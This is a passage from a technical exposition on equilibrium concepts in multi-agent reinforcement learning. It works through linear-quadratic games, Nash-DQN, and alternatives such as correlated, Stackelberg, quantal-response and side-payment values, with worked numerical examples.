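Its positive solution is p ≈ 1.226, so u_i ≈ −0.344x and the state shrinks to about 0.312x each step. Value iteration from p = 0 gives 1, 1.2181, 1.2255 and 1.2257. It converges because the slope of the right-hand side, γ/(1 + 2γp)³, is at most γ, which makes the update a contraction as long as both players have the same guess. Adding noise of variance σ² to the state raises each player's cost by γpσ²/(1−γ), about 11σ², and does not change the policies.

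If the players instead minimised the sum of their costs, each would use u_i ≈ −0.406x and pay about 1.203x².

| Policies | Next state | Cost to player 1 | Cost to player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium: both use −0.344x | 0.312x | 1.226x² | 1.226x² |
| Joint optimum: both use −0.406x | 0.188x | 1.203x² | 1.203x² |
| Player 1 deviates from the joint optimum to −0.306x | 0.288x | 1.182x² | 1.259x² |

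The equilibrium cost exceeds the joint optimum because of free-riding. A smaller x lowers both players' future costs, but each player weighs only their own savings against the cost of acting, so both do too little. The equilibrium cost is only 2% above the joint optimum, but both totals include the current step's x², which the players cannot avoid. Excluding that term, the difference is 11%.

### When the equations have several solutions

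Now let the state grow by a factor a if nobody acts, so that x' = ax + u_1 + u_2. Write u_i = −k_i x and c = a − k_1 − k_2, so that x' = cx. In an equilibrium, both k_1 and k_2 solve the same quadratic equation,

γc k² − (1 − γc²) k + γc = 0.

Either the players use the same k, or they use the two different roots, whose product is 1 and whose sum is 1/(γc) − c. Since k_1 + k_2 = a − c, the second case requires c = 1/(γa). Two different positive numbers with product 1 always have a sum above 2, so a − 1/(γa) must be above 2. For γ = 0.9, this means that a must be above about 2.45. The game with a = 1 therefore has only one equilibrium in linear policies, while the game with a = 3 has three:

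| Equilibrium for a = 3 | Player 1's action | Player 2's action | Costs of players 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal effort | −1.278x | −1.278x | 3.20x², 3.20x² |
| player 1 does most of the work | −2.168x | −0.461x | 6.51x², 1.38x² |
| player 2 does most of the work | −0.461x | −2.168x | 1.38x², 6.51x² |

The uneven equilibria sustain themselves because a player who expects to do most of the work later gains more from a small x now, and so works harder now.

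Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, extend this analysis to n players with a one-dimensional state. Such a game can have up to 2^n − 1 equilibria in linear policies (127 for seven players), and their algorithm finds all of them. In their experiments, there were most equilibria when the players had similar costs. They also show that discounting allows equilibria in which the state grows forever, because costs stay finite as long as the state grows by a factor below 1/√γ per step (1.054 for γ = 0.9). There can be even more equilibria if policies may include a constant term, and Huang and colleagues prove that one of their examples has infinitely many.

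The starting guess determines which solution value iteration reaches. For a = 3, equal guesses lead to the equal-effort solution. From the guesses p_1 = 1 and p_2 = 0, the first two rounds give (5.26, 1) and (6.55, 1.35), close to the solution in which player 1 exerts most of the effort. The update never reverses the order of the two guesses, so the player with the higher guess ends up with the higher cost.

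Salizzoni, Hall and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games*, found the same pattern in a game with average costs and a = 5, where one player's actions cost twice as much as the other's. From a million starting guesses, the recursion always reached one of the three equilibria. Two of them attract nearby guesses, and the third attracts them along some directions and repels them along others.

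A game with finitely many steps has a single equilibrium as long as the linear system is solvable at every step. In such a game, the starting guess is the cost that players pay after the last step. Salizzoni and colleagues prove that one can obtain any stationary equilibrium of the infinite-horizon game by choosing this final cost.

In their random games, the recursion always converged when the state was one-dimensional. With more dimensions, it sometimes settled into a cycle or kept moving without a pattern. They prove that an exact cycle is a cyclic equilibrium, like the one in the keep-or-send game. Their simulations suggest that exact cycles exist but do not prove it, because a slowly drifting sequence can look like a cycle for a long time.

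When the recursion cycles, controllers that plan several steps ahead, carry out only the first step and then replan can fail to stabilise the system. In one cycle of length five, the policies of a single step would make the state grow if the players used them permanently. Huang and colleagues give conditions on the game's parameters under which the recursion converges when started from zero. Replanning then stabilises the system, even if the players look different numbers of steps ahead.

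### Policy gradient can avoid an equilibrium

Players who do not know the game could adjust K_i by policy gradient. With a single agent, this converges to the optimal policy. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) proved in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games* that it can fail to converge with several players, even if they start very close to an equilibrium.

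They first show that the equilibria are exactly the points at which every player's gradient is zero. Policies that converge must therefore have reached an equilibrium, but they may never converge. In the game with a = 3, for example, players can move away from the equal-effort equilibrium, where both use −1.278x. If player 1 shifts to −1.378x and player 2 to −1.178x, player 1 can lower their cost by working still harder and player 2 by working still less, so their policies move further apart.

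This equilibrium is a saddle point, meaning that it attracts policies in some directions and repels them in others. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that players who start at a random point near a saddle almost surely do not converge to it, however small their steps are. In the game with a = 3, the players can still reach one of the uneven equilibria, because both attract nearby policies.

Other games may have no such alternative. Mazumdar and colleagues generated 1,000 random two-player games with a two-dimensional state for each choice of cost and control parameters. The equilibrium they computed was a saddle in 0% to 25% of the games, depending on these parameters. They ran policy gradient on two of these games, starting near the equilibrium, and in both the policies settled into a cycle around it. The average of the policies over the cycle was not an equilibrium either.

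Zero-sum games do not have this problem. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games*, proved that nested gradient methods always reach the equilibrium.

For general-sum games, the known guarantees need extra conditions. According to *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for N-player General-Sum Linear Quadratic Dynamic Games* (2024), natural policy gradient converges in games with a finite horizon and random noise. *Learning Distributed Equilibria in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Differential Games* (2026) studies games in which a single function approximately tracks every player's gain from deviating, much as in a potential game. *Certified Nash Equilibrium Learning for Nonzero-Sum Jump-Diffusion Games* (2026) proves that policy iteration converges if it starts close enough to an equilibrium and the update shrinks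 small errors near that equilibrium.

### Nash-DQN

Most games are not linear-quadratic, but a smooth Q-function is approximately quadratic near an equilibrium. Casgrain and colleagues use this to avoid solving stage games. They split each player's Q-function into the value of the state and an advantage, which measures how the payoff changes when the players depart from their equilibrium actions:

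Q_i(s,a) = V_i(s) + Adv_i(s,a).

Let μ(s) be the equilibrium actions and d = a − μ(s) the departures from them. The advantage has the form

Adv_i(s,a) = −dᵀM_i(s)d + d_-iᵀΨ_i(s).

Neural networks take the state and output V_i, μ, the matrix M_i and the vector Ψ_i. The Q-function may depend on the state in any way, but in each state it is quadratic in the actions. The block of M_i for player i's own actions must be positive definite, so that player i's payoff is concave in those actions. To ensure this, a network outputs a triangular matrix L, and the block is set to LLᵀ.

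If the other players choose μ_-i(s), player i's advantage is at most zero and equals zero only at μ_i(s). The joint action μ(s) is therefore an equilibrium of the stage game, and V(s) gives the players' payoffs at that equilibrium. The networks output both directly, so training needs no game solver, unlike training in the discrete-action Nash-DQN that Ding describes.

The game with a = 1 fits this form exactly. In costs, with d_i = u_i + 0.344x,

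Q_1 = 1.226x² + 0.688x d_2 + 2.103d_1² + 2.206d_1d_2 + 1.103d_2².

The term 0.688x d_2 corresponds to Ψ_1. There is no such term in d_1, because player 1 is already at a best reply. Player 2's departures have a first-order effect on player 1 because each player ignores how their effort benefits the other.

The training loss is the average squared Nash-Bellman residual over recorded steps (s, a, r, s'):

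‖V(s) + Adv(s,a) − r − γV(s')‖².

If this loss were zero for every state and joint action, V would solve the Nash-Bellman equation with equilibrium actions μ. But if the players always chose μ(s), the advantage would be zero and the loss would test only whether V is the value of the current policy. The players therefore add random noise to their actions, so the loss also tests the estimated value of deviating from μ(s).

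If the next state is random, the loss also includes the variance of V(s'), the same problem Pérolat and colleagues had with their residuals. Welsh and colleagues avoid this by computing V(s') with a slowly updated copy of the network that stays fixed during each training step.

Symmetry between players makes the networks much smaller. If relabelling a player's opponents does not change that player's reward, all opponents can share the same coefficients. If the players also have the same rewards and discount factor, all players can use one set of networks. With five players who each choose one number, the general form needs 105 outputs per state: 15 for each symmetric matrix M_i, four for each Ψ_i, and one each for μ_i and V_i. The symmetric form needs six. The networks also apply the same function to each opponent's state and add the results, so the order of the opponents does not matter.

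### A trading game

Casgrain and colleagues tested the method on five identical traders who buy and sell one asset over five hours and can change their trading rates ten times. The price tends to return to $10, but the traders' combined orders have both permanent and temporary effects on it. Each trader pays transaction costs and a penalty for any holdings left at the end.

They compared Nash-DQN with a form of fictitious play that repeatedly computes one trader's best reply to the others' latest policy and then gives that reply to all the traders. Each round takes about as much computation as training Nash-DQN in full. The two methods found nearly the same policies. In 100 repetitions of 1,000 simulated paths, the average reward did not change significantly when one trader switched to the other method's policy.

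The policies are so similar that this switch is a weak test of whether some other policy would do better. Their agreement is stronger evidence that none would, because fictitious play trains its policy to be a best reply to copies of itself.

Minimising the loss alone sometimes gave inaccurate policies, so Casgrain and colleagues added a penalty on the size of Ψ. The penalty improved performance significantly, but it pushes Ψ towards zero, which is not its true value in a game with free-riding.

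### A market for offset credits

Welsh and colleagues apply Nash-DQN to a model of Canada's market for greenhouse gas offset credits. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that a project has removed or kept out of the atmosphere. Firms that exceed their emission limits pay $50 for each excess tonne they do not cover with a credit. At every step, each firm chooses how fast to trade and the probability of running a project that generates credits. The game has two compliance periods of 24 steps.

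| | Four firms | Eight firms |
|---|---|---|
| Credits needed to offset all excess emissions | 200 | 400 |
| Credits generated, on average | 73 | 252 |
| Reduction in each firm's cost, compared with doing nothing | 15% to 23% | 13% to 44% |

Welsh and colleagues chose the parameters for illustration and did not fit them to data. But the savings are larger than the model's prices should allow. Generating a credit costs $50 and avoids a $50 penalty, and trades only move money between firms. The four firms together should therefore still pay about $10,000, but their reported costs add up to $8,179.

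The problem is clearest for the smallest firm. It generates half a credit at every step, 24 in all, at a cost of $1,200, and its purchases and sales nearly cancel out. The 24 credits save it $1,200 in penalties, so it should gain almost nothing, yet its reported cost falls by $568.

The likely cause is the reward function, which gives double weight to penalty reductions during the first period, as if firms kept their credits after handing them in at the first deadline. Counting the firm's 12 first-period credits twice adds $600.

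The results also do not show that the policies are an equilibrium. Welsh and colleagues compare each firm's cost with the cost of doing nothing, but report no test of whether a firm could gain by deviating. To keep purchases and sales in balance, they add a penalty to the training loss but not to the firms' rewards, so minimising the total loss is not the same as solving the Nash-Bellman equation.

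### What the uniqueness assumption leaves out

The quadratic form does not guarantee the unique stage equilibrium that the method assumes, although Casgrain and colleagues and Welsh and colleagues both state that it does. For example, the payoffs −(a_1 − a_2)² + a_2 and −(a_1 − a_2)² + a_1 have the Nash-DQN form, but every pair of equal actions is an equilibrium. The networks can represent these payoffs with V = t and μ = t for any t. The Q-function is the same for every t, so it does not determine the value of the state.

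As in the restrain-or-take game, the Nash-Bellman equation can have several solutions even when each stage game has a unique equilibrium, and every solution has a loss of zero. In the game with a = 3, identical players who share one set of networks can represent only the equal-effort solution, so sharing networks acts as a selection rule. With separate networks, the result may depend on the random initialisation. In a similar game with two equilibria, *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games* (2026) reports that learning could reach either equilibrium or oscillate, depending on the run.

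Players who train separately may therefore learn policies from different equilibria. In the game with a = 3, if both players have learned to apply little control and use −0.461x, the state roughly doubles at every step. If both have learned to apply most of the control and use −2.168x, they overshoot, and the state changes sign and grows in magnitude by a factor of 1.34 at every step. Their costs are infinite in both cases, although each policy is part of an equilibrium. *ALGAMES* (2021), which describes a solver for games between robots, notes that players must then each decide which equilibrium to follow, and that this ambiguity also arises in autonomous driving.

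Nash-DQN also cannot represent an equilibrium that requires randomising. Suppose both players choose a number between −1 and 1, player 1 gets −(a_1 − a_2)² and player 2 gets (a_1 − a_2)². In equilibrium, player 1 chooses 0 and player 2 chooses −1 or 1 with equal probability. Player 2's payoff is convex in their own action, but the networks can only fit a concave function to that payoff, and they output a single action for player 2 instead of a probability distribution over actions.

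## Putting another solution concept in place of Nash

The Nash operator turns each stage game into one payoff per player, and other solution concepts can do the same. The recursion then has the general form

V(s) = ⊗_a Q(s,a), with Q_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,a) V_i(s'),

where ⊗ is any rule that assigns payoffs to a one-shot game. The minimax value gives Shapley's equation, and friend-or-foe learning uses a maximum or a minimax over a player's own table.

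Ideally, ⊗ would give each stage game a single payoff vector, repeated updating would converge, and no player would gain by deviating from the resulting policies. Convergence depends on how sensitive ⊗ is to changes in the payoffs. If changing every payoff by at most d changes the output of ⊗ by at most Ld, one round of updating multiplies the distance between two value functions by at most γL, so the update is a contraction when γL is below 1. L is 1 for the maximum and the minimax value, but no finite L exists for the Nash operator, because equilibrium payoffs can jump when the stage game changes slightly.

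The operators below can be compared on one stage game, a version of Chicken in which two drivers on a collision course each yield or push on:

| | Player 2 yields | Player 2 pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Player 1 pushes | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The game's Nash payoffs are (7, 2), (2, 7) and, if each player yields with probability 2/3, about (4.67, 4.67). The total payoff is highest when both players yield, but either player could then gain 1 by pushing.

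### Correlated equilibrium

Suppose the device that privately instructs the players in a correlated equilibrium never recommends a crash in Chicken. Let x be the probability that it tells both players to yield, y the probability that it tells only player 1 to yield, and z the probability that it tells only player 2 to yield. Player 1 obeys an instruction to yield if 6x + 2y ≥ 7x, which simplifies to x ≤ 2y. Player 2 does so if x ≤ 2z. Many combinations of x, y and z satisfy both conditions, so the game has many correlated equilibria.

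Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced correlated-Q learning in 2003 with four rules for choosing one. In Chicken they give:

- **Utilitarian** (highest total payoff): x = 1/2 and y = z = 1/4, worth 5.25 to each player.
- **Egalitarian** (highest payoff for the worst-off player): the same equilibrium.
- **Republican** (highest payoff for the best-off player): (7, 2) or (2, 7), a tie that the rule does not break.
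- **Libertarian** (each player computes their own favourite equilibrium and plays their part in it): both push and get 0, which is not an equilibrium.

Greenwald and Hall reported that all four versions converged in their test games, which included small grid games like Hu and Wellman's. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that this evidence came from simulations, not a proof, and that the players ended up at ordinary Nash equilibria that used no correlation.

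Results were worse in later tests with more players. In *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments*, value iteration with the utilitarian rule converged in one grid game and in a repeated Chicken game, where it settled on the probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. It did not converge in most of the other games.

Replacing Nash equilibrium with correlated equilibrium does not remove the problem in the restrain-or-take game. With γ = 0.8, one action is strictly better for both players on either side of the value 2.5, so the stage game there has only one correlated equilibrium, which is also its Nash equilibrium, and the payoff jumps as before. Stationary correlated equilibria are also PPAD-hard to find in general.

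### One player commits first

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader announces a policy and a follower chooses a best reply to it. Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald (2022), in *Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games*, study the case in which the leader loses what the follower gains, and the leader's action can limit what the follower may do. In a market, for example, prices limit what buyers can afford. The recursion is

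V(s) = min_x max_y { r(s,x,y) + γ Σ_s' P(s'|s,x,y) V(s') },

where x is the leader's action, y ranges over the replies that x allows, and r and V are the follower's gains.

Here L is 1, as for the minimax value, because the replies allowed to each of the leader's actions do not depend on the payoffs. The update is therefore a contraction with factor γ, so all stationary Stackelberg equilibria have the same value function, and value iteration converges to it. With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, 70 iterations starting from zero bring the error below 0.01.

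The result needs only continuous, bounded payoffs and closed, bounded action sets, conditions under which a Nash equilibrium in unrandomised actions may not exist. But a round can require a lot of computation, because solving the min-max problem in a single state is NP-hard for general continuous functions.

The guarantee does not hold in general-sum games. In restrain-or-take with γ = 0.8, if both players value A at 2.4, the follower takes and the leader can get at most 1. If both value it at 2.6, the follower restrains and the leader gets 4.08. Goktas and colleagues cite a result by Vorobeychik and Singh that stationary Stackelberg equilibria may not exist in general-sum games, although they do exist in team and potential games.

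In Chicken, the leader announces a push and the payoffs are (7, 2). This outcome is also a Nash equilibrium, so the leader has no reason to break the promise. In other games the leader would gain by breaking it. Suppose the payoffs for Left and Right are (2, 1) and (4, 0) in the top row, and (1, 0) and (3, 1) in the bottom row. Top is better for player 1 in both columns, and player 2's best response to Top is Left, so player 1's Nash payoff is 2. If player 1 leads and announces Bottom, player 2 chooses Right and player 1 gets 3. But once player 2 has chosen Right, player 1 would rather play Top and get 4.

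### Players who choose imperfectly

The Nash operator jumps because a tiny change in payoffs can reverse a player's choice. In a quantal response equilibrium, choices change smoothly with payoffs. As in the logit version of the homotopy method, players choose actions with probabilities proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where the temperature τ is 1/λ. These probabilities maximise expected payoff plus τ times the entropy of the player's own mixture, so the approach is also called entropy regularisation. Garrido-Merchán pairs quantal response equilibrium with the soft Bellman operator, which replaces the maximum in single-agent learning with a smoothed version.

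In zero-sum games this works at any temperature. The entropy terms don't depend on the payoff table, so they cancel when two tables are compared, and L is again 1. *Entropy-Regularized Stochastic Games* (2019) proves that such games have a unique value and that stationary strategies attain it. *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) proves the corresponding contraction for Q.

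General-sum games need a high enough temperature to guarantee a unique equilibrium. In Chicken, if the other player yields with probability p, yielding is better than pushing by 2 − 3p. A change in p changes the probability of yielding in reply by at most 3/(4τ) times as much. If τ is above 0.75, this factor is below 1, so replies contract and the equilibrium is unique. At τ = 1, each player yields with probability 0.571 and gets 4.16 on average. At τ = 0.5, there are three equilibria. *DICE* (2026), which concerns coordination between language-model agents, proves a general criterion of this kind. The temperature it requires grows with the number of agents and with how strongly one agent's behaviour can affect another's Q-values, and is often higher than necessary.

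The recursion can have several solutions even when every stage game has a unique equilibrium. In restrain-or-take with γ = 0.8, restraining beats taking by 0.4v − 1 whatever the other player does, so each stage game has exactly one quantal response equilibrium at any temperature. But if values count only rewards, the recursion has three solutions at τ = 0.7, with A worth 2.5, 4.6 or 9.0. Above a temperature of about 0.78, only the 2.5 solution remains, in which each player restrains half the time, and value iteration converges to it from any guesses between 1 and 10. The two solutions that disappear are the ones in which the players mostly cooperate.

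A perfectly rational player could gain by deviating from such an equilibrium, but the gain in any one stage game is at most τ times the logarithm of the number of actions. In Chicken at τ = 1, the bound is 0.69 and the gain from always yielding is 0.12.

### Adding risk aversion

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, remove the dependence on the game's payoffs by making players risk-averse as well as imperfect. For two players, player i chooses π_i to maximise

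min_p { Σ_a π_i(a_i) p(a_-i) u_i(a) + D(p, π_-i)/ρ_i } − τ_i ν(π_i).

The player imagines an adversary who replaces the other player's mixture π_-i with a mixture p that is worse for the player. The penalty D grows as p moves away from π_-i, and higher risk aversion ρ_i lets the adversary move p further. The function ν, such as negative entropy, penalises mixtures that put nearly all their weight on one action.

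The two players and their two imagined adversaries form a four-player game. Each player and the corresponding adversary have opposed interests, so the payoff tables cancel out of the standard test for a unique equilibrium. What remains depends only on D, ν and the players' parameters. Zhang and Mazumdar (2026), in *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion*, show that for two common choices of D and ν the equilibrium is unique in every two-player game if

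16 τ_1 τ_2 ρ_1 ρ_2 > 1.

If all four parameters are equal, each must exceed 1/2. If both temperatures are 0.2, each player's risk aversion must exceed 1.25.

With a finite horizon, players can then solve the game by backward induction, one easy stage game at a time. The 2024 paper also compares the model with laboratory data on 13 two-player games. With parameters in the range where computation is easy, the model reproduces people's average play to within 1%, so its assumptions roughly match how people behave.

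With an infinite horizon, the update must also be a contraction, and here the guarantees are much weaker. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* proves it for

γ ≤ α / (α + 2c(√A_1 + √A_2)),

where A_i is the number of player i's actions, α measures how strongly the four-player game satisfies the uniqueness test, and c bounds how fast D changes. The theorem requires D to be a metric, but the uniqueness test requires D to be strongly convex in p, and these requirements conflict. For two mixtures a and b with midpoint m, strong convexity makes D(m,a) + D(m,b) smaller than D(a,b), which violates the triangle inequality. Dropping the symmetry of D avoids the contradiction, but α can then be at most √2 c, so the bound never allows a discount factor above 0.2 if both players have a choice.

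Zhang and Mazumdar add a case that avoids this conflict. In it, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ, and γ must still be below a threshold. They prove that, given a contraction, a learning algorithm converges if it updates policies much faster than Q-values. The policies then stay close to the equilibrium of the current stage games, while the contraction moves the Q-values towards its fixed point.

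In experiments, the method gave steadier results than standard methods. In a pursuit game with two learning agents, its average reward over five runs was 36.7 with a standard deviation of 2.7, compared with 35.5 and a standard deviation of 4.9 for the next best method. But some of the experiments used parameters outside the uniqueness condition, so those do not test the theorem. The reward curves also don't show whether an agent could gain by deviating.

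### Values with side payments

If players can pay one another and sign binding agreements, they can maximise their total payoff and then divide it. The cooperative-competitive or "coco" value, which Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai proposed for two-player games, splits the total according to the players' threats. With payoff tables u_1 and u_2, player 1 gets

½ max_a { u_1(a) + u_2(a) } + ½ val(u_1 − u_2),

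and player 2 gets the same with a minus sign before the second term. In Chicken, the best total is 12 and the difference game has value 0, so each player gets 6 and nobody pays. Now suppose a crash costs player 2 an extra 4. Player 1 can then guarantee a lead of 4 by pushing, so the values become 8 and 4. Both players still yield, but player 2 pays player 1 2 because of a crash that never happens.

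*Coco-Q* (Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues, 2013) extended this value to two-player stochastic games and proved that a simple variant of Q-learning finds it. This works because the recursion separates into two familiar ones. V_1 + V_2 satisfies the single-agent Bellman equation for the joint reward, and V_1 − V_2 satisfies Shapley's equation for the difference in rewards. Both updates are contractions, so the solution is unique and value iteration converges.

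The combined update is not a contraction in the usual distance, which is the largest gap in any player's value. In the original Chicken game, suppose player 1's payoffs rise by 0.1 everywhere, while player 2's payoff rises by 0.1 when both yield and falls by 0.1 in a crash. Player 1's coco value then rises by 0.2, twice the largest payoff change, so L is at least 2. The update still converges, because the errors in the sum and in the difference each shrink by the factor γ. After k rounds, no player's error exceeds 2γ^k times the largest initial error.

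The Harsanyi-Shapley value extends the idea to n players. Each coalition plays a zero-sum game against everyone else, with its total payoff minus the others' total as the prize, and the value of that game is the coalition's threat power. Player i's value is the average threat power of the coalitions of each size that include i, averaged over all sizes. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* extends this value to stochastic games in two ways:

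| | HS-S | Coco-S |
|---|---|---|
| Method | solve a full zero-sum stochastic game for each coalition, then average | apply the Harsanyi-Shapley formula to the stage game in each state |
| Contraction | yes, for every coalition's game | not in the largest-gap distance |
| Existence | always | always |
| Uniqueness | always | proved for two players, and for three players with two states |

For other games, Coco-S has a unique solution if the update's derivatives satisfy a certain condition. The condition held in all numerical tests with up to four players and eight states, and the paper conjectures that it always holds. Only Coco-S has the form V(s) = ⊗_a Q(s,a). The HS-S and Coco-S values are the same for two players but can differ for three or more. In a three-player grid game in which the middle player starts closest to the goal, that player's value is 161.6 under HS-S and 185.9 under Coco-S.

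In an escape-room game from the same experiments, two of three players must hold a lever, at a cost of 1 each, while the third leaves and earns 10. Both methods give each player a third of the net total of 8, or 2.67. The player who leaves therefore pays 7.33, and each of the others receives 3.67. Value iteration with correlated equilibria did not converge in this game.

Such payments ensure that every player gets a fair share of the total, but they don't make cooperation self-enforcing, so the agreement has to be binding. In the original Chicken game, for example, the payments are zero, and a player who expects the other to yield still gains 1 by pushing.

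### Is Nash the right target?

Shoham and colleagues accept minimax values in zero-sum games and joint maximisation in games with shared rewards, but they object to using Nash equilibrium both in learning algorithms and as the standard for judging them. They argue that a Nash strategy has no "prescriptive force". A minimax strategy guarantees its player a certain payoff, whereas a Nash strategy is a good choice only if the others play their parts of the same equilibrium. In Chicken, a player who pushes in expectation of the equilibrium (7, 2) gets 0 if the opponent also pushes, expecting (2, 7).

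They add that when there are several equilibria, assuming that something outside the game selects one only hides the problem. If such an oracle exists, they see little reason to use learning for coordination. The assumption is more explicit in Correlated-Q, but they see no reason why the players would have access to the signals it needs.

Another objection is that the equilibrium of a single stage game may not matter to players in a longer game. It does matter at a solution of the Nash-Bellman equation, because the stage games there include all future payoffs and their equilibria form an equilibrium of the whole game. During learning the objection still holds, because the estimated stage games may be wrong.

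Defenders of Nash equilibrium can reply that no other set of policies is self-enforcing, because at least one player could gain by changing only their own policy. If the players know each other's policies and nothing binds them, those policies will not last. This argument supports using Nash equilibrium to test where learning ends, but it doesn't explain how players get there or which equilibrium they reach.

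Which concept fits therefore depends on the purpose. Shoham and colleagues distinguish four:

- **Describing how people learn.** Quantal response and risk aversion suit this purpose, since they model human errors and caution.
- **Controlling several agents from one design.** The agents cannot deviate, so equilibrium plays no role and the designer can maximise the total.
- **Finding learning rules that are themselves in equilibrium.** No player would then gain by adopting a different way of learning.
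- **Designing the best agent for a given class of opponents.** Shoham and colleagues consider this the right goal for AI. They note that the programs in a trading-agent competition predicted market prices and did not compute Nash equilibria.

Garrido-Merchán still lists ways the analogy with single-agent learning fails, including that Nash equilibrium is an inadequate learning target in general-sum games. The list also includes theorems showing that players who don't know each other's payoffs cannot always converge to a Nash equilibrium.

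### What each choice means for cooperation

The operators differ in how often they lead to the outcome that is better for both players, and in what is needed to stop the players deviating from it. The table compares Chicken with the restrain-or-take game at γ = 0.4. In the restrain-or-take game, two players who always restrain get 3.33 each, but the only stationary Nash equilibrium is for both to take.

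| Concept | Payoffs in Chicken | Value of A for each player | What holds the players to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (7, 2), (2, 7) or (4.67, 4.67) | 1 | their own interest |
| Correlated, utilitarian rule | (5.25, 5.25) | 1 | their own interest, given a trusted device |
| Stackelberg | (7, 2) | 1 | the leader's commitment |
| Quantal response, τ = 1 | (4.16, 4.16) | 1.54 | their persistent errors |
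| Side payments | (6, 6) | 3.33 | a binding agreement |

A correlating device helps in Chicken because a player told to yield cannot tell whether the other will yield too. It does nothing in restrain-or-take, where taking is better whatever the other does. Commitment fails there too, because the follower takes even if the leader promises to restrain. Quantal response does slightly better than Nash only because the players restrain by mistake about a third of the time.

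Only the side-payment value reaches the cooperative outcome in both games, and it does so by assuming that agreements are binding. In restrain-or-take, players can cooperate without binding agreements. Suppose both players restrain until somebody takes, and both take from then on. At γ = 0.4, a player who keeps restraining gets 3.33. A player who takes gets 3 now and has a 1/2 chance of staying in A, where the value has fallen to 1, for a discounted total of 3.2. These strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, though not a stationary one, because they depend on past play.
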